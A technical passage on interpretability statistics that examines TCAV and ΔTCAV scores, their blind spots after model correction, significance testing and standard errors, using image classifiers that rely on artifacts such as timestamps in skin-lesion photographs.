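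The direction of a concept's influence can differ between layers, so researchers who test several layers should report a score for each. Averaging a score of 1 at one layer with a score of 0 at the next gives 0.5, which looks like no influence.

### ΔTCAV

A score above 0.5 indicates that the artifact mostly raises the output, and a score below 0.5 that it mostly lowers it. (An appendix to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, by Pahde and colleagues, has these the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, since its formula counts positive sensitivities.) Both are signs of reliance. A classifier that treats band-aids as evidence against melanoma may have a TCAV score of 0 for band-aids, and it relies on them as consistently as another classifier with a score of 1 relies on timestamps. Correction studies therefore often report the distance from 0.5:

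$$\Delta\text{TCAV} = |\text{TCAV} - 0.5| .$$

It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower values are supposed to be better after a correction. It can also be averaged over artifacts or classes, whereas raw scores of 0 and 1 would cancel out.

The disadvantage is that ΔTCAV doesn't show when a correction has reversed the artifact's influence. Dreyer and colleagues put timestamps on half of the ImageNet photographs of tench, a type of fish. The uncorrected ResNet18 had a TCAV score of 1.00 for the timestamp, and after RRR the score was 0.08. The timestamp had gone from favouring the class in every image to counting against it in almost all of them. ΔTCAV falls only from 0.50 to 0.42, which makes the correction look as if it did very little. Reporting the TCAV score next to ΔTCAV makes the reversal visible.

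### What the sign count leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, as Kim and colleagues point out, adding that one could use a measure based on magnitude instead. The following invented cases each have ten images:

| Ten sensitivities | TCAV | ΔTCAV | Mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten of 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| ten of 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| five of 2, five of −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
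| ten of exactly 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| nine of 0.01, one of −5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.491 | 0.509 |

The first two models have the same ΔTCAV, although the first is 2,000 times as sensitive. The third model has the best possible ΔTCAV but is as sensitive as the first, which could happen if a timestamp made dark lesions look more like melanoma and pale ones look less like it. In the last row, the score reflects a positive influence in nine images out of ten, but the only sizeable influence is negative.

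The fourth model does not respond to the artifact at all, yet it gets the worst possible ΔTCAV. Its sensitivities are all zero, and the TCAV score counts only images with sensitivities above zero, so its score is 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a flaw of the definition, since negative sensitivities also produce a score of 0. The same problem occurs even in the two-dimensional example from *Navigating Neural Space*, where the head ignores the artifact and the pattern CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. Pahde and colleagues equate this with a TCAV score of 0.5, which is the sensible reading, but their formula gives 0.

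The head in that example is linear, so the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every image. The TCAV score of a linear head can only be 0 or 1, so ΔTCAV is 0.5 for every CAV, including a random one. Even if a small error in estimating the pattern CAV changed the sensitivity only from 0 to 0.001 or −0.001, ΔTCAV would be 0.5. The head tends to be more nearly linear the closer the layer is to the output, so extreme scores at late layers are weaker evidence than they look.

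### Why corrected models are the hardest case

An uncorrected model that relies heavily on a timestamp usually has sensitivities well away from zero, with meaningful signs. Correction pushes the sensitivities towards zero, where their signs mean least. RR-ClArC penalises $S(x)^2$, whose derivative with respect to the sensitivity is $2S(x)$, so the push towards zero is 100 times weaker at a sensitivity of 0.01 than at 1. The penalty also does not favour equal numbers of positive and negative values. A very successful correction can therefore leave every sensitivity tiny and positive, with a ΔTCAV of 0.5.

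Dreyer and colleagues report both kinds of measure, so readers can see how they differ. In one experiment, they hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images in ISIC2019, a change that people can hardly see. They then corrected a ResNet18 in four ways, including A-ClArC, which adds the artifact's direction to the activations of all images during fine-tuning so that the model learns to ignore it. The last column gives the mean absolute sensitivity as a percentage of the uncorrected model's.

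| Correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, inserted | TCAV | ΔTCAV | Mean absolute sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.8% | 56.8% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| RRR | 78.7% | 61.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 80% |
| P-ClArC | 60.8% | 59.9% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 107% |
| A-ClArC | 77.1% | 65.0% | 0.98 | 0.48 | 22% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.5% | 71.2% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 1.3% |

By ΔTCAV, A-ClArC removed almost none of the artifact's influence and RR-ClArC removed about half. Mean absolute sensitivity, however, fell by 78% with A-ClArC and 99% with RR-ClArC. Excluding P-ClArC, the models with lower sensitivity are also more accurate on images with the hidden message, while ΔTCAV doesn't distinguish the uncorrected model from the one corrected with RRR. The 99% drop is not independent evidence for RR-ClArC, because the method directly penalises the size of this sensitivity.

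P-ClArC is a special case because it does not change the head. Sensitivity measured at the head's input should therefore stay roughly the same, so 107% is unsurprising. Measured before the projection, the sensitivity is always zero in theory, which gives a ΔTCAV of 0.5. In practice, rounding errors might turn some of these zeros into tiny positive or negative numbers, and the score could then be almost anything. Neither measurement is much use for judging P-ClArC.

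### Reporting the size of the sensitivities

The simplest remedy is to report two averages with the TCAV score:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i), \qquad \overline{|S|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |S(x_i)| .$$

The mean sensitivity shows the direction of the overall influence, and the mean absolute sensitivity shows how strong the influence is, even when positive and negative effects cancel. Together they distinguish all five cases in the invented table. Pahde and colleagues also switch from ΔTCAV to the sensitivities themselves for their vision transformers to get finer-grained results.

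An average sensitivity needs a scale, because a CAV of length 1 doesn't show how far the artifact moves the activations. This distance is the average of $h^{\top} d_i$ over the paired images. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a distance of 4, the expected change in the output is about 2. The scale of the output also matters, as it does for relevance, because halving all of a model's logits halves every sensitivity without changing any predicted class. Dividing the sensitivity by the standard deviation of the logit over clean images removes this dependence.

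For a corrected model, the magnitudes of the sensitivities are usually more informative than their signs, but not always. In CelebA, people with visible collars seldom have blonde hair, and Dreyer and colleagues corrected a VGG16 that used collars to predict hair colour. A-ClArC moved the model's TCAV score from 0.37 to 0.44, which more than halved ΔTCAV, but the mean absolute sensitivity rose by 3%. Accuracy on images with collars improved from 82.8% to 90.4%, in agreement with ΔTCAV. Differences in scale may explain why the mean absolute sensitivity disagreed.

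Zeros should count as neutral. With $n_+$ positive sensitivities and $n_0$ zeros among *n* images, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{n_+ + \tfrac{1}{2} n_0}{n},$$

which gives 0.5 for ten zeros, and so a ΔTCAV of 0. Schnoor and colleagues likewise assign the value ½ to an image whose gradient is zero, as part of a score that replaces the abrupt jump at zero with a smooth curve. The adjustment does nothing for ten values of 0.001. For those, researchers can set a threshold below which a sensitivity counts as negligible and report the shares of positive, negative and negligible images. The threshold should come from something outside the corrected model, such as the sensitivities of a model trained without the artifact.

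### A check on models that must use one part

Pahde and colleagues also tested the TCAV score on their FunnyBirds networks. A single part, such as a red wing or a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each of the ten classes. The networks had to use this part because all other parts varied at random. Each class had 500 training images and 100 test images. For each class, they computed ΔTCAV for the defining part on images of that class, then averaged the ten results. A sound measure should give an average close to 0.5.

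With pattern CAVs, the average was exactly 0.5 for both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Filter CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier gave lower averages in both networks. In maps of the sensitivity at each image position, the filter CAVs added noise in places unrelated to the part. This may explain the lower averages, because the total sensitivity is a sum over all positions. Suppose a wing covers 9 positions of a 7 × 7 grid and contributes 0.3 at each, while noise contributes −0.1 at each of the other 40. The total is 2.7 − 4 = −1.3, so the wing appears to count against its own class. Pahde and colleagues observed this reversal of sign with VGG16.

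In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached 0.5, although the maps did not locate the parts well. The sensitivity was positive across the whole grid, and Pahde and colleagues say this is why noise mattered less. The nearly linear head may also have helped, since only one ReLU, average pooling and a linear layer separate the last convolution from the output. But EfficientNet-B0 has a similarly simple head, and its filter CAVs still fell short of 0.5.

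The check is a good argument for pattern CAVs but a lenient test of ΔTCAV, because a measure that always returned 0.5 would pass it. Tails and feet varied at random in every class, so computing ΔTCAV for them would have shown whether the measure stays low for parts that carry no information about the class. A defining part should raise the output for its class, so its TCAV score should be 1, but a CAV pointing in exactly the wrong direction would score 0 and still get a perfect ΔTCAV.

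### Small changes and whole artifacts

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but a timestamp is either in the image or not. The two can differ greatly when the output saturates, meaning that it stops responding once the artifact's signal is strong enough. Let *s* be the position of the activations along *h*, with *s* = 0 for a clean image and *s* = 3 for the same image with a timestamp, and consider two heads:

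| Head | Output, clean → timestamp | Sensitivity, clean | Sensitivity, timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × min(*s*, 1) | 0 → 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 × max(*s* − 2, 0) | 0 → 4 | 0 | 4 |

The timestamp raises the output by 4 in both. The first head saturates at *s* = 1, so measuring its sensitivity on timestamped images, as correction studies do, gives zero. The second responds only to a strong signal, and measuring on clean images gives zero. Averaging the derivative over the whole path from one image to the other gives the right answer for both:

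$$\tilde f(a + d) - \tilde f(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla_a \tilde f(a + \alpha d) \cdot d \; d\alpha ,$$

where *d* is the paired reference direction. Each head has a slope of 4 over one third of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average slope is 4/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 4.

Probabilities saturate even when logits don't. With two classes, the sensitivity of a probability *p* is $p(1-p)$ times that of its log-odds. This factor is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. If researchers use probabilities, the model that relies most on the timestamp can therefore have the smallest sensitivity on timestamped images.

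Saturation may explain why the uncorrected VGG16 in the running example had a ΔTCAV of only 0.14, even though the timestamp made it misclassify most images. The choice of CAV can't explain the low value, because Pahde and colleagues used each image's own paired reference direction. Either many of the gradients were close to zero, so their signs meant little, or the timestamp's influence had different signs in different images. The mean absolute sensitivity would help to tell which.

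Even a mean absolute sensitivity of zero doesn't guarantee a successful correction. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to vision transformers trained with three different artifacts:

| Artifact | Sensitivity, before → after | Accuracy with artifact, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle | 1.47 → 0.00 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.81 |
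| Timestamp | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Brightness | 0.38 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.80 |

The sensitivity vanished, but the artifacts did nearly as much damage as before. RRR left a sensitivity of 0.24 for the microscope circle and raised accuracy to 0.59. Saturation is one possible explanation for the remaining damage. The artifacts may also move the activations in directions other than *h*, which the penalty does not cover. This second explanation is perhaps likelier because the CAVs came from the end of the network. Computing the sensitivity at several points between the clean and the artifact-inserted activations would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it is zero along *h* at every point and the output still changes, the effect must come through another direction.

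## Testing whether a TCAV score differs from chance

Any two sets of images give a CAV, even two random sets with no meaningful difference. The TCAV score of such a random CAV may be far from 0.5, especially in late layers. A score of 0.9 for the timestamp is therefore evidence of reliance only if random CAVs seldom score that far from 0.5. Researchers can check this with three tests, each of which compares the score with something different.

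### Three tests

Kim and colleagues repeat the whole calculation many times and test the average:

1. Keep the artifact images and draw a new set of random images to compare them with.
2. Fit a CAV and compute its TCAV score.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 500 times.
4. From the mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s_T$ of the *r* scores, compute

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{r}} .$$

The null hypothesis is that the mean score is 0.5, and a two-sided t-test rejects it if *t* is far enough from zero in either direction. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

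Nicolson and colleagues compare the artifact's scores with those of random CAVs:

1. Fit 30 CAVs, using the same artifact images each time but different random images.
2. Fit random CAVs by pairing the sets of random images with one another.
3. Compute the TCAV scores of both groups and compare their means with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances.

The null hypothesis is that the two means are equal, and Nicolson and colleagues reject it at p < 0.01. They found that the mean score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random sets reverses a pattern CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Individual random CAVs can still have extreme scores.

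The third test is a permutation test from Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, and it uses the same images throughout:

1. Fit a CAV with the true labels and record how far its score is from 0.5.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images, fit a CAV to the shuffled labels and record the same distance.
3. Repeat the shuffling, for example 500 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose distance is at least as large as the true one.

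Here the null hypothesis is that the labels are interchangeable, so a CAV trained on the real labels should score like one trained on shuffled labels. If 10 of 500 CAVs trained on shuffled labels have scores at least as far from 0.5 as the timestamp CAV's score, p = 0.02.

### Why more runs make almost anything significant

Suppose the TCAV scores for a timestamp have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10 runs,

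$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.05/\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.3,$$

which is not significant. With 500 runs, *t* is about 8.9, which is significant at any usual threshold. The model and the timestamp's influence are the same in both cases. With 500 runs and this standard deviation, any mean above 0.505 or below 0.495 passes the test of Kim and colleagues at a threshold of 0.025.

Meaningless concepts can have a mean score other than 0.5, so a significant difference from 0.5 is not useful evidence that the model relies on the artifact. The repetitions vary only the random images and keep the same artifact images, test images and trained model, so any accident in the choice of artifact images affects every run in the same way.

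As an extreme case, suppose we label 50 random images as the "artifact" images and compare them with 500 other random sets of 50, using pattern CAVs and a linear head. Each run scores 1 if the "artifact" set has the higher mean activation along the head's gradient, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the share of the 500 sets that have a lower mean activation than the "artifact" set. Because the "artifact" set is itself just one of 501 random sets, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.025, the t-test calls the meaningless concept significant about 90% of the time with 500 runs, compared with 36% with 10 runs, so the additional runs make the test worse.

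Welch's test has the same weakness. The artifact's CAVs all share one set of images, while the random CAVs come from many sets whose chance differences average out. The permutation test does better because it compares one score with the spread of individual scores from shuffled CAVs. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.5, about 92% of them will be at least as far from 0.5 as a score of 0.52, so a score of 0.52 would not be a sign of reliance.

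Drawing new artifact images for each run would also help, where there are enough of them. The covariance formula that Schnoor and colleagues give for pattern CAVs shows what is at stake:

$$\text{Cov}(h) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the activations with and without the artifact. With 50 artifact images, the first term remains at $\Sigma_+/50$ however many random images the researchers add. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, experiments with different numbers of concept examples confirm that larger concept sets give more stable CAVs and sensitivities.

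A dataset can also run out of random images. Five hundred non-overlapping sets of 50 would take 25,000 images, almost all of ISIC2019. Researchers usually draw the sets from a smaller pool, so the sets overlap, which violates the t-test's assumption that the runs are independent.

### False positives on sharks and aprons

Pfau and colleagues compared their method with TCAV's t-test on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated. They tested whether textures influenced the class "great white shark" and whether colours influenced the class "apron" in GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet. They used five layers spread evenly through the network, 500 permutations and a significance threshold of 0.05, and counted every significant result as a false positive. After a Bonferroni correction, their method had a false positive rate of 0% for both classes, while the t-test had a rate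 of 100%.

The comparison involves more than the choice of test, because Pfau and colleagues also changed the score. Instead of a derivative, they take a step of fixed length along the CAV and count the images whose class probability does not fall. They separated the two changes for the shark, without the Bonferroni correction:

| Compared with | Score based on a step | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
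| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| CAVs from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |

Most of the improvement comes from the permutation test, but only when it is combined with the new score. Using the permutation test with the ordinary TCAV score should reduce false positives but not eliminate them. Pfau and colleagues argue that the t-test fails because the CAVs from shuffled labels are not normally distributed, as the test assumes, and because it underestimates the variance. Shuffled labels are probably also a fairer comparison than random vectors, because their CAVs come from real activations and so point in directions in which the activations vary.

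These percentages rest on very few tests. The shark percentages are consistent with 15 tests, which would be three textures in five layers: 2 false positives out of 15 is 13%, and 14 out of 15 is 93%. Even if the 15 tests were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 18%.

It is also unclear whether all the positives were false. Pfau and colleagues say they do not know whether GoogLeNet uses texture to recognise sharks. Sharks are fairly smooth, so the network may well treat stripes or dots as evidence against a shark, in which case a significant score would be correct. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the correct result is known, but CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false positive rate might not apply to trained ones. For an inserted timestamp, a network trained without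 timestamps is a better negative control.

The permutation test can also fail to detect strong reliance. With a linear head, the scores from true and shuffled labels are all equally far from 0.5, so the p-value is 1 even if the model relies entirely on the timestamp. Nicolson and colleagues avoid layers with no nonlinearity after them for this reason. The test probably has little power in the layers just before those layers as well.

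With paired images, shuffling by swapping the labels within each pair can cause the same problem. If the timestamp always moves the activations in the same direction, every CAV from swapped labels points in that direction or the opposite one. Its score is as far from 0.5 as the true CAV's, so again nothing is significant. Shuffling the labels across all the images mostly avoids this, because the groups then also differ in their lesions.

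### Why the sign may never settle

Using more random images in each run makes the CAV itself more reliable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, when the concept examples are fixed and the number *N* of random examples grows, the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The proof requires some mild conditions, including that the CAV converges to a definite direction. The same rule holds for pattern CAVs and for the concept sensitivity of any one image, because that sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient.

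The TCAV score does not have to follow, because it depends on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose that the choice of random images makes the timestamp's CAV come out as either (1, 0.1) or (1, −0.1), with equal probability. Three possible gradients give very different results:

| Model | Gradient | Sensitivity | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | (1, 1) | 1.1 or 0.9 | always positive |
| Corrected, gradient turned away from the artifact | (0, 1) | 0.1 or −0.1 | a coin flip |
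| Corrected, whole gradient reduced | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.011 or 0.009 | always positive |

Using four times as many random images would halve the error in the CAV, so the sensitivities in the second row would become 0.05 or −0.05. The sign would still be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving a variance of 1/4, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. RR-ClArC aims for this situation, so the TCAV score can become less reproducible as the method works better.

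Averaging over many test images doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score stable across runs, since the images all share the same CAV. If every image has the gradient (0, 1), all the directional derivatives change sign together and the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run. If half of the images have the gradient (0, −1) instead, the sign changes cancel and the score is 0.5 every time. When the score jumps, each run has a ΔTCAV of 0.5, but the average score is 0.5, which gives a ΔTCAV of 0. Researchers should therefore average the scores before taking the distance from 0.5.

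Few sensitivities in a real network are exactly zero. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity of an image as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*, so that its sign is positive with probability

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is a tenth of σ, the sign is positive in 84% of runs with 100 examples and in practically all runs with 2,500. If μ is a hundredth of σ, it takes 100 times as many examples to get the same results. Strictly speaking, then, only a sensitivity of exactly zero stays a coin flip forever, but a small one can behave like a coin flip with any number of images that a researcher is likely to have.

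Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image and text models in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* show the variance of the TCAV score levelling off in many settings. The researchers fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to results for between 10 and 300 random examples. The square root of *b* estimates the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited random examples:

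| Network and layer | SVM | Logistic regression | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, layer 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ResNet50, layer 3 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| BERT (film reviews), layer 4 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The researchers attribute the levelling off largely to images with sensitivities near zero. This can't be the whole explanation for SVMs, because their CAVs also remain variable as *N* rises. In layer 2 of ResNet50, raising *N* from 10 to 300 reduces the fitted variance of the SVM's CAV only from 0.79 to 0.50, compared with a drop from 0.73 to 0.03 for the pattern CAV. The curves extrapolate well beyond the data, so their exact limits are uncertain, but they are another reason to prefer pattern CAVs for measuring reliance.

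### Averaging over several CAVs

Researchers usually stabilize a TCAV score by averaging several, a method Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. They divide their examples into *s* separate sets, fit a CAV to each and report the mean of the *s* TCAV scores. If the sets are independent, the variance of the mean is 1/*s* times the variance of a score from one of the sets. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* confirmed in an experiment that dividing 2,000 random images into more sets gave a more stable average. The paper recommends many sets of modest size for a stable TCAV score, but one large set for a stable CAV, such as one used to correct a model.

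Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice about scores. Dividing 400 examples into four sets leaves 100 for each CAV, so each CAV is noisier and more of the signs are wrong. That pulls the average towards 0.5 even when the artifact influences the model. A stable score can therefore be uninformative, since a measure that always returned 0.5 would have no variance.

### A score that allows for uncertainty

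Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth function. For image *i*, let $g_i$ be the gradient, $S_i$ the sensitivity and $\tau_i$ the standard error of $S_i$ that comes from estimating the CAV:

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{g_i^{\top}\,\text{Cov}(h)\,g_i}\,, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

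A sensitivity many standard errors above zero counts as almost 1, one far below zero as almost 0, and one close to zero as about ½. The parameter κ sets how sharply the function rises, and as κ grows, the function approaches the ordinary count of signs.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for κ. With κ = 1, each image contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior information. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV with *s* sets and a variance that is never larger. An image with an estimated sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.05 counts as 1 in the ordinary TCAV score. In the smooth score, it counts as 0.66 with κ = 1 and 0.58 with κ = ½, the setting for *s* = 5.

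With these formulas, we can compare all the options for a single image and a fixed number of examples. Each table entry gives the mean and standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of the examples. The last column is for a true sensitivity of twice the standard error of a CAV fitted to all the examples.

| Method | True sensitivity zero | True sensitivity clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
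| TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-TCAV, 4 sets | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Multi-TCAV, 25 sets | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |
| Smooth score matching 4 sets | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |
| Smooth score with κ = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

Multi-TCAV improves greatly on a single CAV when the true sensitivity is zero. When the true sensitivity is clearly positive, dividing the examples into four sets makes the score less accurate and slightly more variable than using one CAV. The smooth score that matches four sets has a smaller standard deviation than Multi-TCAV in both columns, and its variance is about a third lower when the true sensitivity is zero.

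The smooth score still doesn't measure how strongly the artifact influences the model. It compares each sensitivity with its standard error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.05 counts as 0.51. With 10,000 times as many examples, the standard error would be 0.0005 and the same sensitivity would count as 0.98. The mean absolute sensitivity is therefore needed alongside this score, as it is with the ordinary one.

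### The bird experiment

Schnoor and colleagues tried these methods on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and attributes. They trained a nonlinear head on a frozen, pretrained ResNet18, using three random seeds. They examined ten attributes and ten species, with 40, 160 or 400 examples for the CAV, and drew the examples 250 times in each setting. Multi-TCAV used five sets.

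The results mostly agreed with the theory. The ordinary TCAV score varied most, and the smooth score matched to Multi-TCAV varied least while staying close to Multi-TCAV's average. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of attributes, so it matters more for borderline attributes than for obvious ones. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/*N*, and the variance of the scores fell more slowly.

Accuracy was judged against two reference directions for each attribute. The first was the difference between the mean activation for all birds with the attribute and the mean for all birds without it. Because attributes are more common in some species than in others, this direction may partly represent species. The second was the average of the differences within each species, with every species weighted equally.

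The choice of reference changed the results considerably. The smooth score with κ = 1 agreed best with the pooled reference, but the more cautious setting generally did better against the species-balanced one. For some of the smooth scores, the error against the species-balanced reference rose slightly with more examples. The CAVs were converging on the pooled direction, and as the random noise shrank, the difference between that direction and the species-balanced one became easier to see.

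Smoothing therefore corrects for uncertainty about the CAV, but it cannot fix a CAV that points in the wrong direction, as Schnoor and colleagues note. The three significance tests can't fix this either. For example, a timestamp CAV that mainly represents melanoma will easily pass a test against CAVs from shuffled labels. When an artifact occurs in several classes, it would be better to average the differences within each class and shuffle the labels only within classes, so that every shuffled group keeps the same mixture of lesions.

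### Testing many layers, classes and artifacts

A thorough evaluation might cover three artifacts, eight classes and five layers, or 120 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about six will be significant by chance if the model relies on none of the artifacts and each test is sound. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 99.8%. Nicolson and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 would reduce the expected number to 1.2. A Bonferroni correction for all 120 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0004 and keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%, whereas a correction for two hypotheses would lower the threshold only to 0.025.

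The permutation test takes a lot of computation at such thresholds. With 500 permutations, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/500 = 0.002, which is low enough for at most 25 tests. For 120 tests, researchers need about 2,400 permutations each. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of permutations must grow in proportion to the number of layers, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers. They save time by stopping as soon as a significant result is impossible. At a threshold of 0.01 with 500 permutations, for example, they can stop after the sixth shuffled CAV that scores as far from 0.5 as the true one. Their formula can give a p-value of exactly zero, which overstates the evidence. Counting the true labelling as one of the permutations avoids this.

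Developers testing a corrected model hope to find no significant reliance on the artifact. A strict threshold, such as one set by a Bonferroni correction, makes reliance harder to detect, as does using fewer runs or images. The model correction can therefore appear to succeed because the test was weak. Showing that the remaining reliance is negligible requires a different kind of analysis.

Another problem is that averaging only the layers with significant scores exaggerates the concept's influence, because layers with scores far from 0.5 are more likely to pass the test. Yang and Kim fitted CAVs for dogs at several layers of ResNet50, dropped the layers where the t-test gave a p-value above 0.01 and averaged the TCAV scores of the rest. Their layers included the logit layer, where every score is 0 or 1. If the runs agree, this layer passes the test easily and adds an extreme value to the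 average.

This selection does the most damage in a comparison before and after correction. In an invented example, the uncorrected model has a TCAV score of 0.9 at each of four layers, and all four pass the test:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean of layers that pass | Mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

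After correction, three of the four layers are neutral and fail the test, so they drop out of the average. The average stays at 0.9, as if the correction had done nothing. If the fourth layer had become neutral too, there would be no layers left to average. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layers in advance, on the validation images, and reporting both models' scores at each one.

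## Standard errors and comparisons before and after correction

Correcting a VGG16 with RR-ClArC and a pattern CAV lowered its ΔTCAV for the timestamp from 0.14 to 0.10. This drop of 0.04 could be due to chance, depending on how much both figures would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment. The standard error of each figure is its estimated standard deviation over such repetitions. It depends on what the researchers repeat, because new test images, new examples for the CAV, new masks and a new training run change the result by different amounts.

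### Sources of chance

The choice of test images is the easiest source to account for. If a model classifies a share *p* of *n* independent images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so an accuracy of 0.28 on 2,533 images has a standard error of 0.009. The same formula applies to a false positive rate and to a TCAV score with a fixed CAV. For an average, such as mean artifact relevance or the mean paired change, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across images.

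The first formula is unreliable when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. If a timestamp changes none of 300 predictions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

The bootstrap works for any measure:

1. Draw *n* images from the test set at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the clean and artifact-inserted versions of each image together.
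2. Recompute the measure on the drawn images.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

If the test set has several images per patient, researchers should draw patients instead of images, because ten photographs of one patient carry less information than one photograph each of ten patients.

For the examples used to fit the CAV, the bootstrap resamples the images with and without the artifact separately, then refits the CAV and recomputes the score. Researchers often refit on random subsets instead, as Pahde and colleagues did 500 times for each CAV on FunnyBirds. The results then vary less as the subsets get larger, because larger subsets share more examples. For a pattern CAV, the spread is about equal to the correct standard error when each subset contains half of the examples, but only a third of it when each contains 90%.

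A bootstrap doesn't reveal wrong labels, because it resamples the same mislabelled examples. Pahde and colleagues computed CAVs for a VGG16 trained with timestamped images, labelling a growing share of clean images as timestamped. As that share grew, the filter CAVs quickly diverged from the reference direction, while the pattern CAVs stayed close to it.

If researchers also used the CAV to correct the model, different examples would have led to a different corrected model, so each repetition has to include the correction. In the same experiments, one correction took between 20 minutes and 2 hours, so five or ten repetitions are more realistic than 2,000, which would take at least four weeks on one processor.

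Masks add no error when the researchers drew the artifact themselves. A computed mask depends on the CAV, so researchers should recompute it in each repetition. It can also depend on the annotator. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe a procedure in which annotators inspect the images that score highest along the CAV, correct the labels, refit the CAV and repeat. Another annotator might choose different examples and get different masks. If three people outline the artifacts and the resulting artifact relevance is 0.24, 0.26 and 0.31, the mean is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.02, which more test images would not reduce.

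Two training runs on the same data usually give different networks, for instance because the images come in a different random order. If the results of *R* runs have standard deviation *s*, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{R}$. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors each way, but it needs 2.78 with five runs and 4.30 with three. Repeating only the correction leaves out the variation from the original training, so it's better to train several uncorrected models and correct each of them.

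### The RR-ClArC results

The preprint of *Navigating Neural Space* reports standard errors for RR-ClArC results with five kinds of CAV. For VGG16 and the timestamp, the standard error is 0.01 for each accuracy and relevance figure and 0.02 for each ΔTCAV.

| CAV used for correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, inserted | Artifact relevance | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (uncorrected) | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
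| lasso | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| ridge | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| logistic | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| pattern | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

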